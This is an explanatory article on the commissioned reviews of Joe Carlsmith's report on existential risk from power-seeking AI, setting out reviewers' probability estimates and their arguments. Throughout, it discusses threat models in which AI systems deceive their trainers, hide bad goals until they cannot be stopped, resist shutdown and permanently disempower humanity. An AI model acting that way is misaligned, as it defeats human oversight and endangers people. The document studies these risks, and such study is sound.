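# The commissioned reviews of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

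## The report, the questionnaire and the reviewers

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a senior research analyst at the American funder Open Philanthropy, finished *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a long report on whether advanced AI systems might permanently take power from humanity. He estimated a chance of about 5% that this would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins most of its long-term potential. Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft, most of them using the same questionnaire, and published twelve of the reviews with many of Carlsmith's replies. The reviewers' estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

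Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended more than $200 million in grants in 2020, for causes as different as farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform and the risks of advanced AI. Its in-house research programme, "worldview investigations", studied questions that bear on how to divide the money. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that these questions drew on several academic fields but matched the methods of none, so an analyst had to learn large literatures without becoming expert in them and spend a lot of time getting feedback from experts. The plans for 2021 included work on the risks of transformative AI, and Carlsmith's draft was part of that programme. Carlsmith (2021) invited feedback on 28 April in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* and described the views in the draft as rough and personal, not the institution's.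 A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a later LessWrong discussion, remembered expert review as the usual "last mile" of these projects and gave Carlsmith's report as the example.

### The argument in six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he called APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It plans agentically if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model can represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. Such a system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would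 happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off.

AlphaGo makes plans, but it models only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't an APS system either, unless it chooses its words to advance some objective. An APS system doesn't have to match humans at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together.

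Carlsmith singled out these systems because of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would find power useful and so tend to seek it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable planner with the wrong objectives might also try to defeat the people dealing with it. Carlsmith broke the worry into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

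1. Timelines, 65%. By 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. Carlsmith drew on earlier Open Philanthropy forecasts and on expert opinion, and thought a figure below 10% would be "weirdly confident".
2. Incentives, 80%. There will be strong incentives to build them. The other 20% came mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised tools will do the work, with little need for planning and strategic awareness.
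3. Alignment Difficulty, 40%. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith thought that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might go a long way.
4. High-Impact Failures, 65%. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways that cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. One ground for doubt was that Carlsmith expected warning shots first, meaning serious but recoverable AI failures that could prompt people to correct course.
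5. Disempowerment, 40%. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith saw a very big difference between that and a trillion-dollar disaster, though he thought a world that had reached the disaster would already be in dire trouble.
6. Catastrophe, 95%. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith admitted to not having thought about this one very much.

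Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the probability that all six are true is the product: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. The running product after each premise is 65%, 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and 5.1%.

Carlsmith treated the result as tentative. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, such as one that begins with an accidental deployment. In a comment under the announcement, he gave a range from 0.1% to 40%. He also warned in the report that the people he talked to most about the subject were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He acknowledged the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of reaching too low a total by splitting a claim into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. By May 2022 his own estimate had risen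 above 10%.

### The questionnaire

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* is a form with twenty questions that takes a reviewer through the argument in order. Reviewers first said whether the project's framing made sense to them. Then they summarised the key argument, picked out the reasoning they found most informative, and said whether the report was clear, reasonable and convincing. The summary let Carlsmith check whether a reviewer who disagreed with him had the same argument in mind. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, summarised the argument in eight stages, and Carlsmith accepted this as basically what he had meant, apart from a few details that were more specific than he intended.

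After that, the form followed the report's sections. Open Philanthropy restated Carlsmith's main points in a few lines, then asked for comments or objections and a probability for the relevant premise. Near the end, Open Philanthropy listed Carlsmith's six probabilities, asked whether any looked unreasonable, and asked for the reviewer's own overall probability that all six premises hold. In the last two questions, it asked for permission to publish the answers and to name the reviewer.

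Carlsmith's numbers appeared near the end of the form, but this did little to keep the answers independent, because reviewers had already read the report, which ends with those numbers. One reader who tried the exercise after publication reported anchoring hopelessly on almost everything in it.

Open Philanthropy asked for probabilities, saying that even rough ones are better than words like "plausible" or "significant risk". In a footnote, it used a bet to explain what such a probability means. Someone who thinks a claim is less than 10% likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1 than if the claim comes true.

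The wording of the premises caused more trouble than the notion of a probability. Garfinkel was unsure which instances of power-seeking should count under Alignment Difficulty, and assumed some minimum level of seriousness. He also found it hard to judge High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment separately, because a trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or a policy that slows economic growth, and some of these are much more frightening than others. Carlsmith agreed that there was some ambiguity, and he warned in the report that people who disagree about a premise may have different things in mind.

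Reviewers emailed the finished form to a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, who planned to share the answers with him by default so that he could improve the next version. Reviewers could also send private remarks separately, comment on their own copy of the draft, and email or call Carlsmith with questions while they read. Carlsmith then added replies, marked with his initials, to the text of the reviews, so the published versions often show his answer next to the objection.

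Some of these exchanges are about definitions. Garfinkel proposed a neater definition of an APS system, as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected that this would include a system that only produces plans for others and never acts on them. Other exchanges are about substance. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gave several pages of general feedback before the answers, and Carlsmith replied to many of the bullet points individually, sometimes at greater length than the original point.

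Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about AI, wrote free-form comments instead of filling in the form. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* includes Carlsmith's inline replies and a few quick responses to them. This format let Soares set out his case in his own order, but he gave three probabilities, while the form asked for six.

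### How the reviewers came to be chosen

Carlsmith posted *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* on 16 December 2021. Ten of the twelve reviewers now on the list are named. They are Garfinkel, Soares, four philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace), two forecasters of AI progress (Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland), the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An academic economist who focuses on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this format.

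A commenter on LessWrong asked what Open Philanthropy had been aiming for in its choice of reviewers and remarked on the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers. Carlsmith answered that Open Philanthropy had approached a few reviewers because it expected them to have well-developed views that disagreed with the report, in one direction or the other, and it wanted the best objections. It approached a few more to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. Others answered a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and the rest were found in various other ways. Carlsmith would have liked more reviews from mainstream machine-learning researchers, but said that learning how that group in particular reacted had not been the priority.

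That is a fair account of the aim, but it leaves a gap in the evidence. Alignment Difficulty depends largely on how far training can shape a system's behaviour, and people who train systems for a living are an obvious group to ask. The two anonymous reviewers come closest to fitting that description.

The reviewers were also closer to the funder than the word "outsider" suggests. Karnofsky's list of major grants for 2020 includes ongoing support for the Global Priorities Institute, and Carlsmith thanks Garfinkel and Soares in his acknowledgements for input on earlier stages of the project. These ties don't show that anyone softened a review, and Soares plainly did not. But a funder that selects reviewers for strong disagreement on both sides will get a wide spread of estimates, whatever the spread among experts in general.

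Carlsmith later added Lifland's review to the collection on 14 October 2022 and Levinstein's on 10 July 2023. On 18 October 2023 he added answers from a nearly identical survey of 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range forecasting questions. The collection therefore mixes opinions from different years. Aschenbrenner's review, dated 10 August 2021, gives his views as of about July of that year.

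### The estimates

Carlsmith's post includes a summary of every reviewer's probabilities. The table below lists them in order of their totals, with his own original numbers in the last row. "Missing" means the summary has no separate figure, and an asterisk marks a figure explained under the table.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
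|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99%* | 50% | missing | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1%* | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | missing | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
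| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30%* |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65%* |
| Soares | 85% | missing | 95%* | missing | missing | 95%* | >77% |
| Carlsmith (for reference) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |

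The second anonymous reviewer may have meant more than 0.99% for Timelines, not more than 99%, and may have misread the Catastrophe premise. Soares gave his first 95% to something like Alignment Difficulty, assuming only that Timelines holds. His second 95% covers everything from deployment to existential catastrophe, so it combines the last three premises. Lifland's estimate rises from 30% to between 35% and 40% if it includes any existential catastrophe that comes about through AI.

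Most totals match the product of the six premise probabilities, allowing for rounding. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but his total of 65% is a direct estimate of the overall probability.

Seven reviewers gave totals below Carlsmith's 5% and five gave totals above it. The sixth and seventh of the twelve totals are 2% and 3.5%, so the median lies between them. The median of the ten reviews in the original post was 2%, and the two reviews Carlsmith added later both came from people above 5%. Because adding two people moved the median, it describes this group but is a poor guide to expert opinion.

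Some reviewers may also have anchored on Carlsmith's estimates. Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for Incentives, Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures, and Garfinkel, Tarsney and Wallace all gave Carlsmith's 80% for Incentives. They may instead have agreed with him. The totals differ widely because reviewers disagreed with him sharply elsewhere, most of all on Alignment Difficulty, where the answers range from 0.1% to 95%.

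Carlsmith's summary also has a "main objections" column. It is a digest of the reviews, though readers can easily mistake it for the reviewers' own words, and its emphasis does not always match theirs. For example, the entry for Aschenbrenner begins with longer timelines, but in the review Aschenbrenner named two main disagreements with the report, one about correction (whether people could stop misaligned systems after deployment) and one about catastrophe.

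## Reviewers who put the risk below 5%

The seven reviewers below Carlsmith's 5% had different reasons for their low estimates. Wallace's 2% depends on his 10% for the Timelines premise. With Carlsmith's 65% there and Wallace's own figures for the rest, the total would be about 11%. The first anonymous reviewer's 2% depends in the same way on a 10% for High-Impact Failures, and would be about 15% with Carlsmith's 65%. Apart from that one answer, each of these two reviewers was more worried than Carlsmith. Garfinkel and Thorstad disputed the argument's central idea, that an AI with somewhat wrong goals would seek power.

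### Would a flawed system seek power?

Carlsmith's total risk estimate is about 13 times Garfinkel's 0.4%. Garfinkel gave lower probabilities for Timelines (30% against Carlsmith's 65%) and Alignment Difficulty (15% against 40%), which together account for a factor of nearly 6. Garfinkel named Alignment Difficulty as the most important disagreement.

In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel distinguished two claims that are both called instrumental convergence. He accepted that for the vast majority of possible goals, the best course of action includes harmful grabs for power. But he doubted that a real APS system with flawed objectives will very probably seek power, which is the claim Carlsmith relied on. For example, developers might use human feedback to train an AI to avoid violence and doors marked "FIRE EXIT", in an environment with only one such door. In a new building, the AI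 might walk through other fire exits but still never hurt anyone. It would be misaligned, but the flaw would not make it seek power.

Carlsmith found the example useful. He suspected that goals about outcomes lead to power-seeking more readily than rules about how to act, and said his report needed to be clearer about the difference.

Garfinkel's other example was a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. Almost every possible journey requires the engine, so almost every goal about journeys favours turning it on. But a trainer who wants the engine off can give negative feedback whenever the car starts it. A thousand more speeds would multiply the possible journeys without making the training any harder. Counting the goals that favour an action therefore doesn't measure how hard it is to train the action away.

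A real APS system is far more complicated than a toy car, and Garfinkel considered whether that changes the answer. He thought that for feedback to turn a helpful personal assistant into a system able to take over the world, the assistant would have to make many clumsy takeover attempts along the way, and people would have to keep rewarding them. Carlsmith replied that he worried more about systems that hide bad goals. A science AI, for example, might pick up the goal of learning as much science as possible, even if that harms people. If it understands its situation, it will behave well until nobody can stop it, and the rewards for behaving well will reinforce the bad goal. Carlsmith admitted that this was "a pretty specific kind of story" and said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen.

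Garfinkel and Carlsmith also disagreed about the human example. Carlsmith had observed that people seek power, as instrumental convergence would predict. Garfinkel answered that violence was often advantageous in human evolution, whereas developers would almost never reward an AI for it. Most people still rule out killing an acquaintance, he argued, and an AI almost never rewarded for violence might rule it out more reliably. Carlsmith counted this among his main sources of optimism, but he had doubts about defining what to train against. An AI that has learned not to murder might freeze people instead, and developers want some kinds of power-seeking, such as learning useful information.

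Garfinkel asked whether a useful AI that is very unlikely to kill everyone is more like a plane that is very unlikely to crash or pants that are very unlikely to explode. Engineers have to work hard to keep planes from crashing, but no sensible way of making pants would cause them to explode. Carlsmith liked the comparison and agreed that the outlook is much better if power-seeking isn't a natural failure for these systems.

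### Objectives, modules and planning

Some of Garfinkel's doubts were about vocabulary. He thought that talk of an AI's "objectives" makes readers imagine something single-minded. His example was a couch potato, who makes plans and understands what power is, and so meets two of the three conditions for an APS system, but mostly stays at home and plays video games. Describing this behavior as a balance of objectives, each pursued to the limit, makes it sound like strapping thousands of rockets to an object and hoping that it stays still, but Garfinkel saw no such fragile balance in real couch potatoes.

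Carlsmith replied that couch potatoes do have objectives, and would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He argued that developers need an AI that resembles a couch potato but also beats the best humans at science, strategy or hacking, and that at that level of ability even modest objectives could become dangerous. He then partly conceded the point, since many excellent scientists resemble couch potatoes in their attitude to power.

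Garfinkel also doubted that a single system would do the work. Thousands of people and many pieces of software developed the International Space Station, and the AI systems that take over such projects might form a similar network. In that case, the history of institutions would be a better guide than human psychology, and keeping people involved at key points would be a more promising safeguard. Carlsmith agreed that he would be more optimistic in that case, but he expected much of the important thinking to still happen inside the modules, where developers would have to rely on machine learning. He cared about modularity only if it made systems easier to understand or control.

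Garfinkel and Carlsmith's longest misunderstanding was about planning. Garfinkel wrote that a feedforward network with frozen weights, which passes its input through a fixed series of layers and no longer learns, could not plan at all. Carlsmith thought it could. In the comments under the published reviews, Garfinkel used AlphaGo to explain his view. AlphaGo normally uses tree search, which simulates sequences of moves before choosing one and finds better moves when given more time. Without tree search, the network chooses a move in a single pass. With enough training it might play just as well, but extra time wouldn't help it, and Garfinkel did not call this planning.

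Kokotajlo suggested that a big enough network might learn to run something like simulations inside that single pass. Garfinkel conceded that this was conceivable on a looser meaning of "planning", but only with a huge number of layers. Carlsmith then distinguished the two meanings and named them after himself and Garfinkel. In "Joe-planning", simulations help determine what the system does, and in "Ben-planning", they also improve its policy for the future. He proposed a test in which the system gets the same problem twice, to see whether the first round of simulation could improve the second answer. The test does not quite capture Garfinkel's idea, because a Go program that discards its search after each move would fail it but would still play better with more time.

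Carlsmith's argument requires only Joe-planning, because a system that simulates the consequences of its actions can find that power would help, even if no earlier system sought it. Carlsmith agreed that Ben-planning is more dangerous, since such a system can change its behaviour without new data. In his review, Garfinkel raised a related worry that planning inside an opaque simulation could hide the clumsy early attempts that would otherwise alert people. He remained unsure how much risk planning adds.

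### Thorstad and the case against instrumental convergence

Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% is about 233,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, mostly because they disagreed on two premises. Thorstad gave Alignment Difficulty 0.1% and Carlsmith gave it 40%, a factor of 400. For Disempowerment, Thorstad gave 0.5% and Carlsmith 40%, a factor of 80. Multiplied together, these make a factor of 32,000. The other four premises contribute a further factor of only about 7, mostly from Incentives. With Carlsmith's figures for Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, Thorstad's total would have been about 0.7%, higher than Garfinkel's.

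According to Carlsmith's summary of the review, Thorstad asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and was sceptical about permanent disempowerment. Thorstad has since developed the first objection in two papers. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) challenges the mathematical arguments for instrumental convergence, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) also addresses the informal ones.

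In the 2026 paper, Thorstad distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that things like power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, while its defenders often argue only for Goal Realization. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

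A misaligned AI isn't necessarily dangerous. One that values green tea slightly too much, for example, is harmless. To be dangerous, an AI would have to put far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight on something else that disempowerment hardly counted. Thorstad doubts that language models will be this badly misaligned, because they understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because it shows only that the model can recognise the right answer, and Carlsmith's deceptive science AI would give the same one.

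The mathematical argument comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues, who in 2021 modelled an agent moving through a finite set of states and collecting a reward in each. They defined the power of a state *s* as:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, V\* is the value of the best plan starting there, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power is therefore an average ability to get what one wants later. Turner and colleagues proved that if the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states favour the first state as favour the second. Shutdown leads only to more shutdown, so most shufflings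 favour staying on.

Thorstad has three objections. First, staying switched on falls far short of disempowering humanity. Second, Turner and colleagues only conjectured that their agents would also take resources from others. Third, he imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the AI counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, then by the same theorem the AI would tend to go there. So either adding Dreamland is an easy safety fix, or counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

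Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about an agent by shuffling its rewards if its values come from training. He uses himself as an example, valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more ways to shuffle the values that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Garfinkel had made much the same point with the toy car example.

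The best reply is that an AI might lack the values that restrain people. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, a companion page to a book on superintelligence, argues that an AI with strange goals is a threat through indifference, even if it has no wish to harm anyone. This answers the bank example, because Thorstad has scruples that compete with the money and an indifferent AI would have none. The reply still needs a reason to expect training to produce such an AI, and *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* offers one. If developers reward an AI for results on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, training may favour systems that gather resources and power, because these help with the tasks. Its author had earlier given this threat a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic.

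Neither text is a reply to Thorstad, but the second meets his objection better than the theorems do, because it describes a process that could give an AI the wrong values. The strength of the effect depends on what developers train for. So Thorstad is right that nobody has established Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but justifying a figure of 0.1% for Alignment Difficulty also takes a very low starting estimate or positive evidence that alignment will be easy. In a forum comment, Thorstad explained that he leaves his own probabilities out of academic papers because the arguments there don't give adequate grounds for them.

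### Keeping rogue systems in check

Aschenbrenner put the risk at 0.5%. He found very costly failures plausible but thought people would contain the damage. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he described human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that hold each other in check. China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and a very large military, and Amazon has great power and its own aims, yet neither has taken over the world. He argued that a misaligned AI would face rival AIs, specialised cyber-defence systems and governments that could bomb its data centres or intercept shipments of chips. To take over, it would have to seem harmless for years while rival militaries handed control to systems that all shared the same hidden flaw.

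Carlsmith replied that humans compete with each other constantly and no single human has taken over the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens. He argued that competition among AIs protects people only if people and the tools they control can still compete. AI systems could also share a flaw without conspiring, because if nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. He added that most of the computing power goes into training, so a finished system could be dangerous with a small share of the world's chips. He conceded that bargaining between people and several weaker misaligned systems was a source of comfort.

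Both men argued from precedent, but China and Amazon consist of people, whose abilities are roughly those of the people opposing them. If APS systems stay close to that level for long enough, Aschenbrenner's checks have time to work. Carlsmith expected the gap between APS systems and people to widen, and regarded these defences as a temporary fix unless someone also solved alignment.

Aschenbrenner based his 50% for Catastrophe on two arguments. First, he thought people would fight a badly misaligned AI but might let a mildly misaligned one take over, such as an AI that maximised GDP and neglected opera. Second, he thought an AI might well end up with better values than ours, since evolution was a crude process and still produced human morality. He had mostly left the mild cases out of his 20% for Disempowerment, so the 50% depends largely on the second argument. Carlsmith rejected that argument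 because he saw no reason to expect a system trained to maximise clicks on a website to arrive at anything like human morality.

For the remaining reviewers, Carlsmith's summary gives the main objections:

- Wallace suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with knowing how to build an APS system at all, and doubted that developers would teach goals with anything as crude as training data. The first anonymous reviewer similarly thought that greater capability might require better control.
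- The first anonymous reviewer expected warning shots and feedback to prevent high-impact failures. This reviewer also rejected Carlsmith's comparison with climate change, because far more actors can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems.
- The second anonymous reviewer, at less than 0.001%, thought Carlsmith had neglected the links between human misuse of AI and misalignment. Misuse might supply the warning shots that lead people to correct course.
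- Tarsney, at 3.5%, was somewhat more optimistic about avoiding high-impact failures. He also found it plausible that, where AIs took power against people's wishes, people ought to have given it to them. Garfinkel raised a related possibility in explaining his 75% for Catastrophe: humans might otherwise mistreat AI systems on a large scale.

### The superforecaster panel

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, ran the superforecaster survey with money from Open Philanthropy. The 21 forecasters first answered alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they worked as a team, challenged each other and revised their answers. Some other superforecasters also added their own answers there. After a final round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

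| Premise | Carlsmith's original estimate | Superforecaster median |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The forecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, for which their medians multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They expected alignment to be hard but did not expect the failures to grow into a permanent loss of control, so their doubts look more like Aschenbrenner's than like Garfinkel's or Thorstad's.

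The six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but the median overall forecast was 1%. This difference does not necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two premises. The first answers 90% and 20%, the second 20% and 90%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%. But each person's own answers multiply to 18%, 18% and 4%, and the median of those is 18%. A forecaster may also estimate the overall probability directly, without multiplying.

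In answer to supplementary questions, the forecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. If AGI does arrive by then, they gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Carlsmith noted that 40% for AGI and 80% for APS systems are compatible because the definitions differ, but he left open whether the definitions justify so large a gap.

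Carlsmith shifted his view only somewhat towards the panel's. Its written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust the forecasts themselves on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. Still, he reasoned that higher forecasts would have made him more confident, so lower ones had to make him less confident. He also accepted that good forecasters' greatest advantage may be in weighing considerations, which is hard to argue about in writing.

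His reason for setting aside the 40% on Catastrophe is stronger. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe for AIs to permanently disempower humanity is largely an ethical question, and skill at forecasting doesn't give anyone special authority on it. But replacing the 40% with Carlsmith's 95% only raises the product of the panel's medians from 0.2% to 0.5%. Most of the gap between the panel and Carlsmith comes from High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment, which are forecasts about what AI systems will do and whether people can stop them.

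## Reviewers who put the risk above 5%, and the dispute over multiplying

All five reviewers who put the risk above Carlsmith's 5% gave higher probabilities than he did for Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment. They thought misaligned systems would be harder to avoid and harder to stop. Kokotajlo and Soares thought a catastrophe by 2070 was more likely than not.

### How soon, and how suddenly

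Soares, who put the risk at more than 77%, hoped mainly that advanced AI would take longer than he expected. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he gave Timelines 85%, and he told Carlsmith the odds would be much better if AI arrived after 2070. One reason for his 85% was that sceptics could no longer name specific obstacles. Fifteen years earlier, they could say AI was far off because it couldn't recognise images, play Go or write simple programs. By 2021 it could do all of these, and Soares thought the remaining gap consisted mostly of things nobody could specify. He said he would have no right to be indignant if success came in two years, though he didn't claim it was imminent.

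Carlsmith replied that people may not understand AI well enough to recognise the obstacles. He compared AI with brain emulation, where more than fifty years of impressive neuroscience might still have brought researchers less than halfway to the goal.

Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of APS systems by 2030, while Carlsmith gave 20%. Kokotajlo imagined training AI with the methods of the day but a trillion times more computing power. He argued that someone who is 80% sure this would be enough should be about 40% sure that a millionfold increase would be enough, because nobody can tell two such outlandish scenarios apart with much confidence. Carlsmith put the two probabilities at 65% and 25%. Kokotajlo also expected computing power for training to grow by a factor of 100,000 to a million within a decade. Both expected language models to keep getting better at predicting text as they grew, but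 they disagreed about whether an excellent text predictor would be close to an APS system.

Kokotajlo's 77% for Timelines is only 12 points above Carlsmith's 65%, so his early median date for AI does little to explain his overall risk estimate through that premise. As Carlsmith noted in their exchange, the early date matters more if the risk is much higher when AI arrives early.

Soares also expected the change to be sudden. He was thinking of an AI that could kill everyone in an afternoon, for example with microscopic machines that had spread unnoticed into every human bloodstream. He believed that the main obstacle to building such things is the quality of thinking, and that better thinking can lead to sudden jumps in ability. One of his examples was that he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds.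 Carlsmith pointed out that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and that later ones improved step by step. But he found the example of the engineers more convincing than Soares's others, and thought a model ten times larger might think far better.

Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about planning. Soares held that any AI able to design a machine that works in the real world must focus on what the machine will do there, and he counted this as planning in pursuit of an objective. When he filled in all six premises, he gave the Incentives premise 100%. Carlsmith wondered whether useful planning could stay narrow. Squirrels hide nuts for the winter without making other sensible preparations, and AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, carries out clever plans that are no use outside the game. Soares agreed that if AI could design world-saving technology with such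 narrow planning, it would be the best route currently known, but he didn't expect it to work.

### Deployment and warning shots

Soares thought people could fail at alignment even if it wasn't extraordinarily difficult, as long as it took longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable system and someone deploying one. He expected that period to be chaotic. Developers might catch an AI planning to kill everyone, retrain it until the plans no longer showed up in their tests, and carry on. Or they might release a system they knew was unsafe because a government already had a copy and was using it recklessly.

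Carlsmith expected that if the head of an AI company saw literal plans for mass killing, they would do more than order some retraining. He also expected researchers to spend years working with systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem, rather than deploy AI at a single moment and hope for the best. Developers would try the systems in limited settings, see what went wrong and take away their access when necessary. Armed forces, for instance, would not put the first advanced AI they acquired in charge of their nuclear weapons.

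This is a good reply where failures show up early and on a small scale. It is weaker against the deceptive science AI that Carlsmith described to Garfinkel, because that system behaves well in every limited trial. He would need a way to tell such a system from a trustworthy one before it had real power.

Soares doubted that there would be many warning shots to learn from. To give one, an AI would have to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone, and he thought development might pass through that range in a weekend. He also expected people to ignore any warning they got. He counted the coronavirus pandemic as a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, but bet that governments would still not ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. AI has stronger backing than that research, from enormous businesses rather than a handful of academics.

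Carlsmith found this comparison fairly compelling, but offered the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as a counterexample, because these much smaller disasters provoked a very strong backlash against nuclear power. He argued that heavy-handed regulation and suspicion of new technology may look like incompetence but could help with AI. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before others stopped it by turning off the internet, he expected that research bans and even threats to bomb large computing clusters would follow.

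Soares conceded that such a disaster might be enough, but he didn't think it would happen, because only an AI within a narrow band of capability would cause it. His argument about warning shots therefore depends mostly on how narrow that band is, which depends on how quickly AI abilities grow near the dangerous level. Neither the pandemic nor Chernobyl is evidence about that. In response, Carlsmith considered revising his 40% for Disempowerment, since a world with a trillion dollars of damage might already be close to one where people lose control.

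Kokotajlo made a similar argument about warning shots. According to Carlsmith's summary of his review, he thought much of the optimism about AI depended on them and saw many ways that suitable ones might never come. He also had little faith in how people would respond to them, and gave Disempowerment a 95% probability. He argued separately from minimal deference to pessimists. Someone who gives a 10% chance to a view on which catastrophe is 90% likely must put the total risk at 9% or more, even if they think there is no risk on every other view. This argument depends on having good reason to trust the pessimists that much, but it doesn't require settling the six premises first.

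### What it takes to reach safety

Lifland, who put the risk at 30%, thought the report asked the wrong question. Lifland wanted to ask how likely humanity is to reach a "win condition" with AI, a term players of strategy board games use for a position from which they can be fairly confident of winning. For example, the major developers might agree to slow down while safer AI systems policed the dangerous ones and researchers made progress on alignment.

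Lifland's main reason was the number of people who might build APS systems. Safety requires that nobody ever deploys a system that disempowers humanity, but readers of the six premises tend to ask whether one particular system will do so. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing the disaster, the chance that at least one does is 65%. Lifland thought this could justify very high probabilities for some premises, and that people avoid giving such probabilities because doing so feels overconfident.

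Carlsmith answered that the chance of a good future depends on many things outside his report, including human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. He accepted that the report could say more about the need for a state in which no one deploys these systems. Lifland replied that a state can be stable enough to prevent catastrophe without being close to ideal. Lifland's question therefore need not be as broad as Carlsmith feared.

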